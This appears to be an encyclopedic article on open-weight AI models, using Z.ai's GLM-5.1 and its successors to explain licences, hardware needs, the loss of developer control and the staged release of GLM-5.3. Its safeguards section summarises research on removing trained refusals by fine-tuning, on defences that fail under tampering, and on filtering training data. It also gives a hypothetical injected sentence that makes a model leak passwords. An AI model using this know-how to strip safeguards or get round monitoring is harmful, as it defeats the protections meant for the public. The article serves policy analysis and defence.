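# Open-weight general-purpose AI models such as GLM-5.1: control, misuse and accountability after the weights are published

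## What an open-weight model is, with GLM-5.1 as the example

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. People can use a closed model only through a service that its developer runs or authorises. Both kinds include general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, such as translation and programming, and which other companies build into their products. Most of these are large language models, which take in and produce text, and many can also operate other software. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer decide alone who uses the model or what they turn it into, and much of the AI policy debate of 2026 is about this loss of control.

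Open-weight models already account for a good deal of ordinary AI use. In July 2026, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can access hundreds of competing models, were all open-weight and all made by Chinese companies, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). One of those companies was Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu. Its GLM-5.1, published in April 2026, is a fairly typical open-weight release, and the gaps in what Z.ai disclosed about it are typical too.

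### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Software splits the input into tokens, turns each one into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, which multiply and add to produce the probabilities. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights are the numbers the layers multiply by. They start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time to improve the predictions.

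The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, divides a model into three parts: the architecture, the parameters and the code for running it. The parameters, also called weights, are the expensive part, while the other two are easy to obtain. GLM-5.1's architecture, meaning the number and width of its layers and how they connect, fits in a short configuration file. For the running code, Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.1* points to five free software packages, including vLLM and SGLang.

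SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows AI hardware, compared the configuration files of GLM-5.1 and its predecessor GLM-5 and found them identical except for the version number of one software library. The difference between the two models therefore lies in the values of their weights. By Z.ai's own measurements, the new weights raised the score on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws in source code, from 48.3 to 68.7.

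### Using the service and downloading the model

GLM-5.1 came out in both forms at once. A customer of Z.ai's service sends text to the company's computers and pays by the token. At launch, the price was $1.40 per million tokens in and $4.40 per million out. Z.ai sees each request, can refuse it, and chooses which model answers. When GLM-5.3 appeared in August, Z.ai began automatically routing its subscribers' requests for GLM-5.1 to the newer model (DataNorth, *Z.ai releases GLM-5.3*, 2026), so a product that a customer had tested on GLM-5.1 was now running on a different model.

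Self-hosting means running a downloaded model on hardware one owns or rents, without the developer's involvement. Prompts and responses stay on that hardware, no Z.ai account is needed, and the copy keeps working if Z.ai raises its prices, withdraws the model or goes out of business. But the self-hoster has to find the machines and engineers, and no one else watches for misuse.

### Four things that go by the name "open"

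People in the field, including Z.ai, use "open" and "open-source" loosely. The terms can refer to four separate things, and a developer can publish any of them without the others.

The first is the weights. Z.ai has put those of GLM-5.1 on two public repositories, Hugging Face and the Chinese site ModelScope.

A licence is the legal permission that goes with the files. GLM-5.1 has the MIT licence, a short text written for ordinary software that lets anyone use, copy, modify, redistribute and sell the material. It lists no forbidden uses.

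Training code is the software that produced the weights. Z.ai has published part of it, a framework called slime that its team uses for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In its repository *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, the company also recommends slime to outsiders for fine-tuning, which changes the finished model's weights through further training. The repository has no code for filtering the training data or for the first and largest stage of training.

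Z.ai has disclosed least about the training data. The report on the predecessor, the GLM-5 Team's *GLM-5* (2026), gives a total of 28.5 trillion tokens and describes them mostly by kind: web pages, source code, books, scientific papers, and some 10 million pairs of a software problem and the change proposed to fix it. It includes neither the data itself nor a full list of sources. Z.ai published no technical report for GLM-5.1, and the model card refers readers to the GLM-5 report. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM 5.1 Aims for Long-Running Tasks* notes that Z.ai said it had optimised the model for agentic coding (programming work that a model carries out over many steps by itself) but did not say how. The chip maker Nvidia added the model to its own catalogue, and its entry, NVIDIA's *GLM-5.1* (2026), lists the training data's size, collection, labelling and properties as "Undisclosed".

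The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from 2024, is the best-known attempt to set out how much a developer must release for a model to count as open source. It starts from four freedoms, which The Decoder summarises as running the system for any purpose, examining how it works, modifying it and sharing it. To secure them, a developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and data processing, and "data information", which means enough detail about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must also share whatever training data it legally can, though the definition accepts that this will seldom be all of it.

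GLM-5.1 meets the Initiative's requirements for parameters and licence. It partly meets the requirement for code, since slime covers one stage of training. It fails the requirement for data because its training data is described only by type, which isn't enough for even a skilled person to rebuild the model. GLM-5.1 is therefore an open-weight model under an open-source licence, but it is not open-source AI by the Initiative's standard, and neither are most of its competitors. The EU's AI Act applies a different test, with different results.

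The Open Source Initiative argues that data information and training code belong to the "preferred form" for modifying a model, as source code does for a program. This is only half convincing, because published weights help people modify a model much more than they help people examine it. Someone who wants GLM-5.1 to write better legal Italian needs the weights, some good examples and the slime training framework; the original data would add little. But someone who wants to know whether the model learned from stolen text, why it fails at some task, or whether the data contained a piece of dangerous knowledge has very little information to work from.

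### Types of licence

The MIT licence and the similar Apache 2.0 are permissive, meaning they attach almost no conditions. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes an earlier period when such licences were not the norm for AI models and developers used custom ones, as Meta did for its Llama models. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, also had a custom licence until it moved to MIT with its model R1, and many Chinese companies followed in 2025.

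In 2026 several of them brought back some restrictions. The new licences set conditions for large companies, especially those that sell access to the model, but not for small users. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, is one example. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one added condition, that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. The stricter licence for Kimi K3, a year later, requires any company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, affiliates included, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot first. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these releases closely on his blog, credits Moonshot with calling the model "open weight" and never "open source".

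Z.ai took a similar step with GLM-5.3, at a much higher threshold. A company that sells access to models and has revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before any commercial use, and Z.ai alone decides what the review involves. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian firm noze, seems right to conclude that this discretionary approval takes the licence outside the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, but that the licence works just like MIT for any firm of normal size.

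It is hard to tell how much such conditions deter users. Forkast cites download figures as evidence that they do. DeepSeek V4-Flash, under the MIT licence, had 4.65 million downloads, while Kimi K3, under its custom licence, had 2.78 million. But in the same comparison GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller MIT-licensed sibling of GLM-5.3, had only 441,000. It had been out for days and Kimi K3 for over a month, so the counts probably reflect age and reputation as much as licence terms.

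### GLM-5.1 and its relatives

Z.ai released GLM-5.1 on 7 April 2026. The model card for its predecessor, *GLM-5*, lists 744 billion parameters, and Z.ai's repository gives the same figure for GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2. The GLM-5.1 files contain 753.9 billion parameters, which is why Hugging Face and most commentators write 754 billion. The count in the files is the right one for calculating memory requirements.

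About 40 billion of these parameters are active for any one token. GLM-5.1 is a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly all of its layers contain 256 separate blocks of weights, called experts, plus one more that is always in use. For each token, a small component in the layer selects eight of the 256. The model therefore has the stored knowledge of a very large network but does about a nineteenth of the arithmetic that using every weight would take.

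The GLM-5 family grew quickly over the year:

| Model | Weights published | Parameters in the files | Longest input | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | 754 billion | 200,000 tokens | MIT |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 754 billion | 200,000 tokens | MIT |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 753 billion | 1 million tokens | MIT |
| GLM-5.3 | 25 August 2026 | 753 billion | 1 million tokens | Z.ai's own |

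GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to further training. Z.ai offered the model through its own service from 14 August but withheld the weights for about two weeks because the model was skilled at hacking. By then, GLM models had come close to the best closed models. On GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's test of professional knowledge work, the model card for *GLM-5.3* lists a rating of 1769, compared with 1743 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1730 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both American companies have since released stronger models.

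Z.ai opened GLM-5.4, the newest model in the family, to subscribers on 23 November 2026. It can process images, as TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reported, and it runs some of its layers several times per token, which adds computation without adding weights. General access to the service followed on 2 December, at the previous model's price, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). GLM-5.4 was a closed model at launch because Z.ai did not release the weights. The company plans to publish them "after completing necessary safety hardening", a statement quoted in Willison's *GLM-5.4* (2026) that gives no date. It has also announced a significantly larger successor, as Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) reported.

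Z.ai's open-weight rivals are also mostly Chinese, and several have much larger models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max 2.4 trillion and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 1.7 trillion, while Tencent's Hy4 Preview, at 770 billion, is about the size of GLM-5.3. The strongest challenge to closed models came in October from Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its general ability index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 53. Moonshot, too, first offered the model only as a service, and promised the weights for 4 November. Willison said it was the first model headed for open weights to score so high relative to frontier models.

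### How much hardware GLM-5.1 needs

Whether people can use published weights depends first on memory. The chips that run the model must hold all of it, because the model may use any expert for any token. Having only 40 billion active parameters reduces the amount of calculation but not the storage needed. The size in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. At 16 bits, the precision of Z.ai's main release, 754 billion weights take up 2 bytes each, or about 1.5 terabytes in total. The published files of GLM-5.2, which is almost exactly as large, take up 1.51 terabytes.

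Anyone can shrink a model by rounding its weights to fewer bits, a step known as quantisation. It costs some accuracy. Z.ai offers an 8-bit copy of GLM-5.1 itself, and the GLM-5 Team had already included 4-bit rounding in part of GLM-5's training so that a compressed copy would lose less. One Nvidia H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory:

| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | H200 chips needed to hold them |
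|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,508 GB | 11 |
| 8 | 754 GB | 6 |
| 4 | 377 GB | 3 |

These are minimums, because the software also stores intermediate results for every conversation in progress, and these take up more memory as the text gets longer and the number of users grows. Servers usually hold eight such chips, with 1,128 gigabytes in total. The 16-bit version therefore needs two servers, while the 8-bit version fits into one with some 370 gigabytes to spare. That is probably why Hugging Face's listing *GLM-5.1* shows 808,000 downloads for the 8-bit copy and 95,500 for the original.

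A server of this kind is normal equipment for a large company, a ministry or a university computing centre, but far beyond the reach of a household. Cloud companies also rent such servers by the hour, and a customer who runs the weights on one is still self-hosting. Most other users are better off buying access from a hosting company, a third party that runs the model and charges by the token. On the day Moonshot published Kimi K3, OpenRouter already listed seven providers for it, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

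Large size is less of a safeguard than these figures suggest, because capable models keep getting smaller. In August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point below GLM-5.2. It has 27 billion parameters and needs 54 gigabytes at 16 bits or about 14 at 4 bits, which Willison considers an excellent size for a well-equipped laptop. He also found that it generates far too much reasoning text by default, and a single index is thin evidence that two models are equally useful. Even so, a laptop in August could run a model that scored nearly as well as one that needed a server in June.

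### The parties involved

A closed model can reach the public with only two parties involved, the company that made it and the customer, whereas an open-weight model may involve half a dozen that don't necessarily know of one another.

The developer, Z.ai in the case of GLM-5.1, trains the model and publishes the weights. A model repository such as Hugging Face or ModelScope hosts the files for download. Z.ai does not screen who downloads them. The Hugging Face record for *GLM-5.3* (2026) lists the download as not gated, so nobody has to apply for access.

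Hosting companies take the files from there and sell the running model under their own terms. Nvidia offers GLM-5.1 on trial under Nvidia's conditions, with a maximum input of 131,072 tokens, compared with Z.ai's 200,000. Nvidia also spells out the name of the model's attention mechanism as "Dense-Sparse-Alternating", but the GLM-5 Team's report calls it DeepSeek Sparse Attention. A host can evidently run a model without knowing it in detail. Some hosts have a contract with the developer. Yicai reports that Amazon's cloud service Bedrock added GLM-5.3 in October and shares revenue with Z.ai based on use.

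A modifier changes the weights and often publishes the result as a new model. Hugging Face lists 37 quantised and three fine-tuned versions of GLM-5.3 made by other people. Under the AI Act, a deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity, such as a law firm with a contract-checking tool. End users are the people who type the questions or receive the answers.

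One organisation can fill several of these roles. Z.ai developed GLM-5.1 and also sells access to it. A bank that downloads the model, fine-tunes it on its own correspondence and uses it on its own servers is a modifier, self-hoster and deployer, and Z.ai may never learn that the copy exists.

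## Control: which powers a developer gives up by publishing weights

Control over a model consists of separate powers, and publishing the weights affects them differently. Z.ai can see how customers of its own service use GLM-5.1, change the model they use and withdraw it, but it can do none of this with a copy that a bank runs itself.

A developer that offers a model only as a service can see how people use it, filter requests and responses, choose who can use it, and ban accounts. It can also correct a fault for everyone at once, change or retire a version, and withdraw the model. It has these powers because every request passes through computers that it runs or authorises, which a downloaded copy doesn't need.

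| Power | What the developer keeps after publication | Who has the power over a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| See how people use the model | Its own service only | Self-hoster or hosting company |
| Filter requests and responses | Its own service only | Self-hoster or hosting company |
| Choose users | Its own service, plus whatever the licence can enforce | Whoever holds the copy |
| Ban accounts | Its own service only | Hosting company; a self-hoster answers to nobody |
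| Correct a fault for everyone at once | Lost: the correction reaches only the service and those who install it | Each holder, for their own copy |
| Change or retire a version | Its own service only | Each holder, for their own copy |
| Withdraw the model | Lost: the developer can only close its service and delete its own uploads | Nobody |

Publishing the weights weakens all of these powers. Z.ai can still ban a user from its own service, but that user can download the model or open an account with a hosting company. Z.ai loses more of its power to correct or withdraw the model, because those actions are meant to reach every copy.

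Most of the powers pass to whoever runs the copy. A hosting company can log requests, filter them and ban customers much as Z.ai does, though nothing in the files requires it to. Self-hosters have complete power over their own copies and can remove the safety controls, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) pointed out about GLM-5.2. When a model has many hosts, the strictest one protects little, because a user it turns away will look for a laxer one.

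### Why publication is irreversible

Weights are ordinary data, so copying them takes only storage and bandwidth, and the copy works exactly as well as the original. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, says that open-weight models come with "no undo button".

Copies of GLM-5.3 spread quickly. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports 94,403 downloads from the main Hugging Face repository by 2 September, about a week after the files appeared. The counter on Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* later showed 410,074 downloads in a month. These figures overstate the number of users, because one organisation may download the same files many times. They also exclude copies that people share privately or download from other sites.

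Derivatives are even harder to track. Unsloth, a company that makes compressed versions of models, offered its own GLM-5.3 copies from 28 August, and people had downloaded them 74,544 times by 2 September. By then, others had converted the model to several more formats, some for Apple computers and some for Nvidia chips. Each conversion changes the bytes in the files, so a repository that searches for exact duplicates of Z.ai's upload will not find them. Undoing the release would require every holder of every version to delete it, and nobody could check that they had.

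### The weaker levers that remain

Z.ai can delete the files it has uploaded, and a repository can remove copies that other people have posted. Removal makes the model harder to find, but it does not affect copies people have already downloaded, and anyone who has a copy can upload it elsewhere. Removal is most useful in the first hours after a mistaken release, before many people have the files.

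A licence can give a developer legal grounds to object to how its model is used, but licences differ greatly in what they prohibit. The MIT licence of GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 requires users only to keep the copyright notice and licence text with any copy, so Z.ai cannot object under the licence to how someone uses the models. The Chinese company MiniMax lists prohibited uses in the licence for its model M3, as Brand and Lambert note, so it at least has grounds to sue someone who ignores the list.

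To use those grounds, the developer has to learn of the breach, identify the user and find a court with jurisdiction over them. Özcan and colleagues describe the enforceability of such terms as "often limited". They cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all. A licence is also unlikely to stop criminals who are already willing to break hacking laws.

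The security-review clause in the GLM-5.3 licence avoids some of these difficulties because it applies only to very large sellers of access, which are easy to find. noze points out that the clause exempts finished products with the model built in and services that only relay requests to another host. Amazon's cloud service, which offers GLM-5.3, is the kind of business the clause covers. Z.ai has kept some power to choose its users, but only among a handful of the largest hosts. Even there, the clause's scope is uncertain. Brand and Lambert note that the licence does not define "affiliates", though Chinese law defines the term used in the licence's Chinese text.

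New licence terms also don't apply to earlier releases, so anyone who dislikes the GLM-5.3 licence can keep using GLM-5.2 under MIT. Not all developers are trying to keep more control through licences. Google and Meta have both switched to the permissive Apache 2.0.

The developer's strongest remaining means of control is the next version. The developer decides what to train into it, whether to publish it and on what terms. If it is clearly better, most people will switch to it and avoid the old model's faults. Those who prefer the old model, for good or bad reasons, can keep using it.

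### What users gain

The developer's loss of control is often the main attraction for self-hosters. A hospital or law firm can process confidential documents without sending them to Z.ai. But an expert interviewed for Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* warned that users of such models "might not know if they phone home" with their data. Weights are only numbers and cannot open a network connection, but the software that runs them can, and so can a model with permission to operate other programs. A self-hoster worried about leaks can disconnect the machine from the internet, which a customer of Z.ai's hosted service cannot do.

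People who host the model themselves also get a version that nobody else can change or withdraw. Lambert's *GLM-5.3* reports that AI researchers he knows were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release, partly because it ran fast on their own machines and partly because it had "no rollbacks". Someone comparing experiments over several months needs the model to stay the same, and customers of a closed service have no assurance that it will. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to citizens a day before Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. A government that can give orders to a developer can therefore cut off a closed model's customers abroad, while downloaded copies of an open-weight model keep running.

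The third gain is the freedom to adapt the model and use it for work that a developer's filters would block. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models because the leading American models had declined to help. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* describes a similar, smaller case in which a commercial model refused to help an open-source maintainer analyse a flaw in his own software. These defenders benefited from the same loss of filtering that attackers can exploit, and a developer cannot publish weights for only one of these groups.

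### The staged release of GLM-5.3

In a staged release, a developer gives selected users access to a model before releasing it to the public, to allow time for testing and defence. Z.ai announced a staged release for GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model's skill grew faster than Z.ai had expected, with the largest gains in exploiting flaws, or using them to break in.

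Z.ai said these abilities could help defenders but also created "clear dual-use risks", meaning that attackers could use them too. In the statement that Lambert quotes, it said security partners would first evaluate the model in controlled settings. Broader access and the programming interface would follow, and the complete weights would come last, after safety evaluations. In practice, the stages overlapped, because subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan could use GLM-5.3 on the day of the announcement. Only selected partners and verified users could use the most sensitive cybersecurity functions, through a programme that Z.ai, according to KrASIA, called "trusted access".

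Z.ai described several layers of protection: a classifier that screened incoming requests, a monitor that followed the model's written reasoning, and training to refuse malicious tasks. It also opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), and offered to scan other open-source projects for bugs. The company wrote on X that a world full of open targets also needs "an open shield". Axios reported that, in the same post, Z.ai acknowledged it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

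The announcement drew praise and alarm. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, said Z.ai was the first Chinese lab he knew of to publicly justify delaying a release of weights on safety grounds. He took this as a sign that the management of open-weight risks in China was "becoming more sophisticated", according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but its own practice is consistent with the warning. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws, whereas Z.ai's restrictions were temporary.

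The weights came out on schedule or slightly early. noze dates the files on Hugging Face to 25 August, but Z.ai announced the release on the evening of 28 August, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.3*. The files may have been online before the announcement, or Z.ai may have created the repository before opening it to the public. The delay lasted between 11 and 14 days. Li Zixuan of Z.ai said the company used the time for two more weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation.

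### What a delay can and cannot achieve

Delaying publication of the weights gives the developer a last chance to find faults while it can still correct them everywhere. It can also still decide not to publish at all. If partners discover during the delay that the model helps with an attack it should refuse, Z.ai can train it further before anyone has a copy. After publication, the uncorrected version would already be in circulation.

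Defenders can also use the time. If the new model finds a flaw in widely used software, the software's maintainers can fix it before attackers have a copy of the model. Two weeks is very little time for this. Security researchers commonly allow 90 days between reporting a flaw and publishing it, because someone has to write the fix, test it and get users to install it. Z.ai's head start could help with a few urgent flaws, but hardly with most of the thousands in its ledger.

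Delaying the release of the weights cannot extend a service's protections to the downloaded files. The request classifier and the reasoning monitor run on Z.ai's platform, and the "trusted access" rules bind only its customers. Of Z.ai's safeguards, only the trained refusals come with the weights, and users can remove those by further training. Publication therefore ended the restriction on sensitive functions for anyone able to run the model, whether or not Z.ai had verified them.

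KIberblick concludes that outsiders cannot judge how much Z.ai's own delay accomplished. They would need to know what the partners tested, what they found, what Z.ai changed as a result, and what finding would have led it to withhold the weights. The fixed timetable gives some reason to doubt that the delay accomplished much. According to DataNorth, Z.ai stated twice in its announcement that it would publish the weights two weeks after launch, once evaluation and hardening were complete. Setting a date before the tests are finished puts a company under pressure to pass them. Özcan and colleagues propose the stricter approach of opening a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. Z.ai has given no date for the GLM-5.4 weights, so a failed test would not force it to miss an announced date.

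One developer's restraint also achieves less when others have similar models. Lambert writes, "If not GLM-5.3, then another model", and he thinks this kind of safety work barely matters when open weights are coming anyway. He is right about the longer term. GLM-5.3 is GLM-5.2 with more training, and GLM-5.2 was already public, so a well-funded group could have tried to train similar skills into it without waiting for Z.ai. But he overstates the case for the short run, since a few weeks can matter to someone repairing a serious flaw.

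### A serious fault discovered a month after release

Suppose a researcher finds, a month after a model's release, that a sentence hidden in a web page makes the model send its user's passwords to a stranger. If the model is closed, the developer can block the sentence the same day, then retrain the model and switch every customer to the corrected version. Customers don't have to do anything and may never hear of the problem.

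With GLM-5.3, Z.ai could do this for its own service. For everyone else, it could publish corrected weights, replace the files in its repositories, alert the hosting companies it has contracts with, and issue a public warning. It could not write to the people who had downloaded the model, because nobody had to register. Some would receive the correction anyway, since software that loads a model by name from Hugging Face normally checks for newer files when it starts. But many careful self-hosters keep to one version or work offline so that nothing changes without their consent. Makers of compressed copies would have to produce them again, and anyone who had fine-tuned the old weights would have to fine-tune the new ones. Attackers would also learn from the public warning what to try on uncorrected copies.

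Self-hosters can write a filter for the dangerous sentence without waiting for Z.ai, and can share it with others. This is an advantage over using a closed model, where they would depend on the developer to admit the fault and act.

The loss of control matters more when a fault in the model harms other people than when it harms the user. If a model leaks its users' passwords, they have every reason to install a corrected version, and a prominent enough warning will reach most of the important users. If it gives effective help with attacks on other people, the users who want that help will keep the old version, and the developer cannot take it from them. Dangerous abilities are therefore a much stronger reason than ordinary defects to test a model before publishing its weights.

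### A model offered as both a download and a monitored service

Developers commonly sell access to models whose weights anyone can download, as Z.ai does with GLM-5.3. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Scientific American, notes that Moonshot can keep selling API access and subscriptions after publishing weights. Each such company can truthfully say that it monitors usage and bans abusers, but it does so only on its own service, and the same model is available elsewhere without that monitoring.

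Monitoring by the developer of its own service is still useful. Unsloth's smallest compressed copy of GLM-5.3 is 217 gigabytes, and most people, including most would-be criminals, don't have a machine that can run it. Many will use whatever service is cheapest and easiest, and some of them will be caught there. The developer also learns from its own traffic what kinds of misuse people attempt, and can use this to train the next version and warn other hosts. But that traffic is a biased sample, because people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to run the model themselves or choose a host that keeps no records.

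To find out whether its weights are safe to publish, a developer should therefore test them with the classifier, monitor and account checks switched off. Tests of the full service measure how well Z.ai protects its own platform, but those protections don't cover downloaded copies.

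## Safeguards: what protection can stay inside a published model

With the classifier, the monitor and the account checks switched off, the only protection left is what training has put into the weights. All three are system-level safeguards, which run outside the model and don't come with the download. Model-level safeguards are part of the weights themselves. The model has learned to refuse certain requests, or it lacks the knowledge to answer them.

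*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia publish filters alongside their models. These filters help a school or company prevent inappropriate responses from its chatbot, but anyone who runs the model can leave them out. Protection against malicious users who run their own copy therefore depends on how hard it is to change the weights.

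### Why trained refusals come off cheaply

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. A much shorter, later stage rewards the model for declining harmful requests, which changes how it responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study that described fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Someone who has the weights can therefore train away the refusals with little data and computing, without having to teach the model anything dangerous.

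*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the safeguards in 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters withstand tampering. The researchers applied nine kinds of tampering to each model and searched for the most damaging settings. A separate program scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answers were. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test, since a model that complies but has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker. For every model, at least one attack raised the score for harmful answers above 0.74. The test measures willingness more than danger, because models this small know less than large ones, but it suggests that refusals are unlikely to be an effective barrier.

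Fine-tuning on harmless material sometimes weakens refusals by accident, too. A bank that trains a model on its own correspondence may end up with one that refuses less than the original. The bank would have to repeat the safety tests on its own version to find out.

### Training a model to resist tampering

If refusals are easy to remove, a developer might try to make them more resistant to removal. Researchers have mostly worked on safeguards for models that are already trained, either by protecting refusals or by "unlearning", which is meant to remove knowledge the model already has.

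Tamirisa and colleagues published TAR, one of the best-known methods, in 2024. During training, TAR simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model for harm, measures how well the attack worked, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well next time. Circuit breaking, also from 2024, trains the model so that harmful text no longer produces the internal signals it used to, while the signals for ordinary text stay the same.

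Neither held up well in later tests. Developers of such defences often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but Casper and colleagues found that the best last for several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. A step is one update of the weights from a small batch of examples. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to use TAR even as a comparison, because two studies had found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, including five with special defences such as TAR and circuit breaking, and all five failed.

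Some defences fail even without harmful data. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites work in which as few as ten unrelated examples undid state-of-the-art unlearning.

One reason for this fragility is that a model does not store its knowledge of a subject in one place, where it could be cut out (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026). Another is that the defender has to choose which attacks to train against, and the attacker can use a different one. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) assumes an attacker who controls the data, the training method and the number of updates, and who needs a model that both complies and remains capable. A defence could therefore also succeed by making the model lose its capabilities when someone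 tampers with it. But an attacker who ruins one copy can start again with another, so the defence has to work against every attempt.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject from the training text before pretraining, so that the model never learns the material and cannot output it. O'Brien and colleagues ran the best-known test, on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They filtered out biology that could stand in for knowledge about biological weapons without being dangerous in itself.

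The filter had two stages. A program searched every document for terms from a blocklist and passed any document with at least two of them to a small language model, which classified the content as unwanted or not. This took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. In the stricter version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed everything the blocklist caught, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, using 550 billion tokens for each model.

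On general tests, the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one. On questions about the removed subject, they scored at chance when they had to judge each answer separately, and somewhat above chance on multiple-choice questions. The researchers had discarded many of the multiple-choice questions because models could guess the answers without seeing the question. Always choosing the longest answer got 46% right on the original test.

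They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the subject, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, over ten times that of the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles had no effect on them.

The attack was cheap, taking about 17 hours on two H200 chips. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle, because the documents and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to create and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. This is plausible for weapons knowledge that few people have, but nobody has measured how much such data an attacker would need.

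A study from November 2026 gives much smaller numbers. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data of models with up to 1 billion parameters. They also tried adding suppression: after every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step that made it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how much medical text each model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results for the largest size:

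| Protection | Further training needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering individual words and word pieces | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million tokens |

Suppression made the protection 20 times as durable as filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. But all four protections failed, and even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the text the model was trained on. These figures are compatible with those of O'Brien and colleagues, who tested whether a larger model could answer questions. The test here was predicting medical papers, which depends partly on vocabulary and style that a model probably picks up quickly, and a small unfiltered model's performance is easy to match. The figures show that "300 million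 tokens" is the result of one experiment, not a general measure of how long filtering lasts.

Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. It also roughly halved the share of several other biology datasets, which still left a large amount of biology in the training data. Its researchers found no substantial effect when they compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data had not been halved.

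Even perfect filtering cannot stop a model from using information that someone supplies at run time. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a summary of a relevant paper along with each question, and the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers argue that a person who can find the right document can also read it without a model's help. This argument is weaker for models that search the web themselves, or for GLM-5.3, which can take in a million tokens at once, enough for several textbooks. Experts search better than novices, so a model that knows nothing about a subject may also be bad at searching for information about it. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

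Filtering training data works better for keeping knowledge out of a model than for preventing unwanted behaviour. Removing toxic text, for example, does not reliably produce a model that is hard to make toxic, probably because insulting someone takes no specialist knowledge.

### Keeping hazardous knowledge in a removable part

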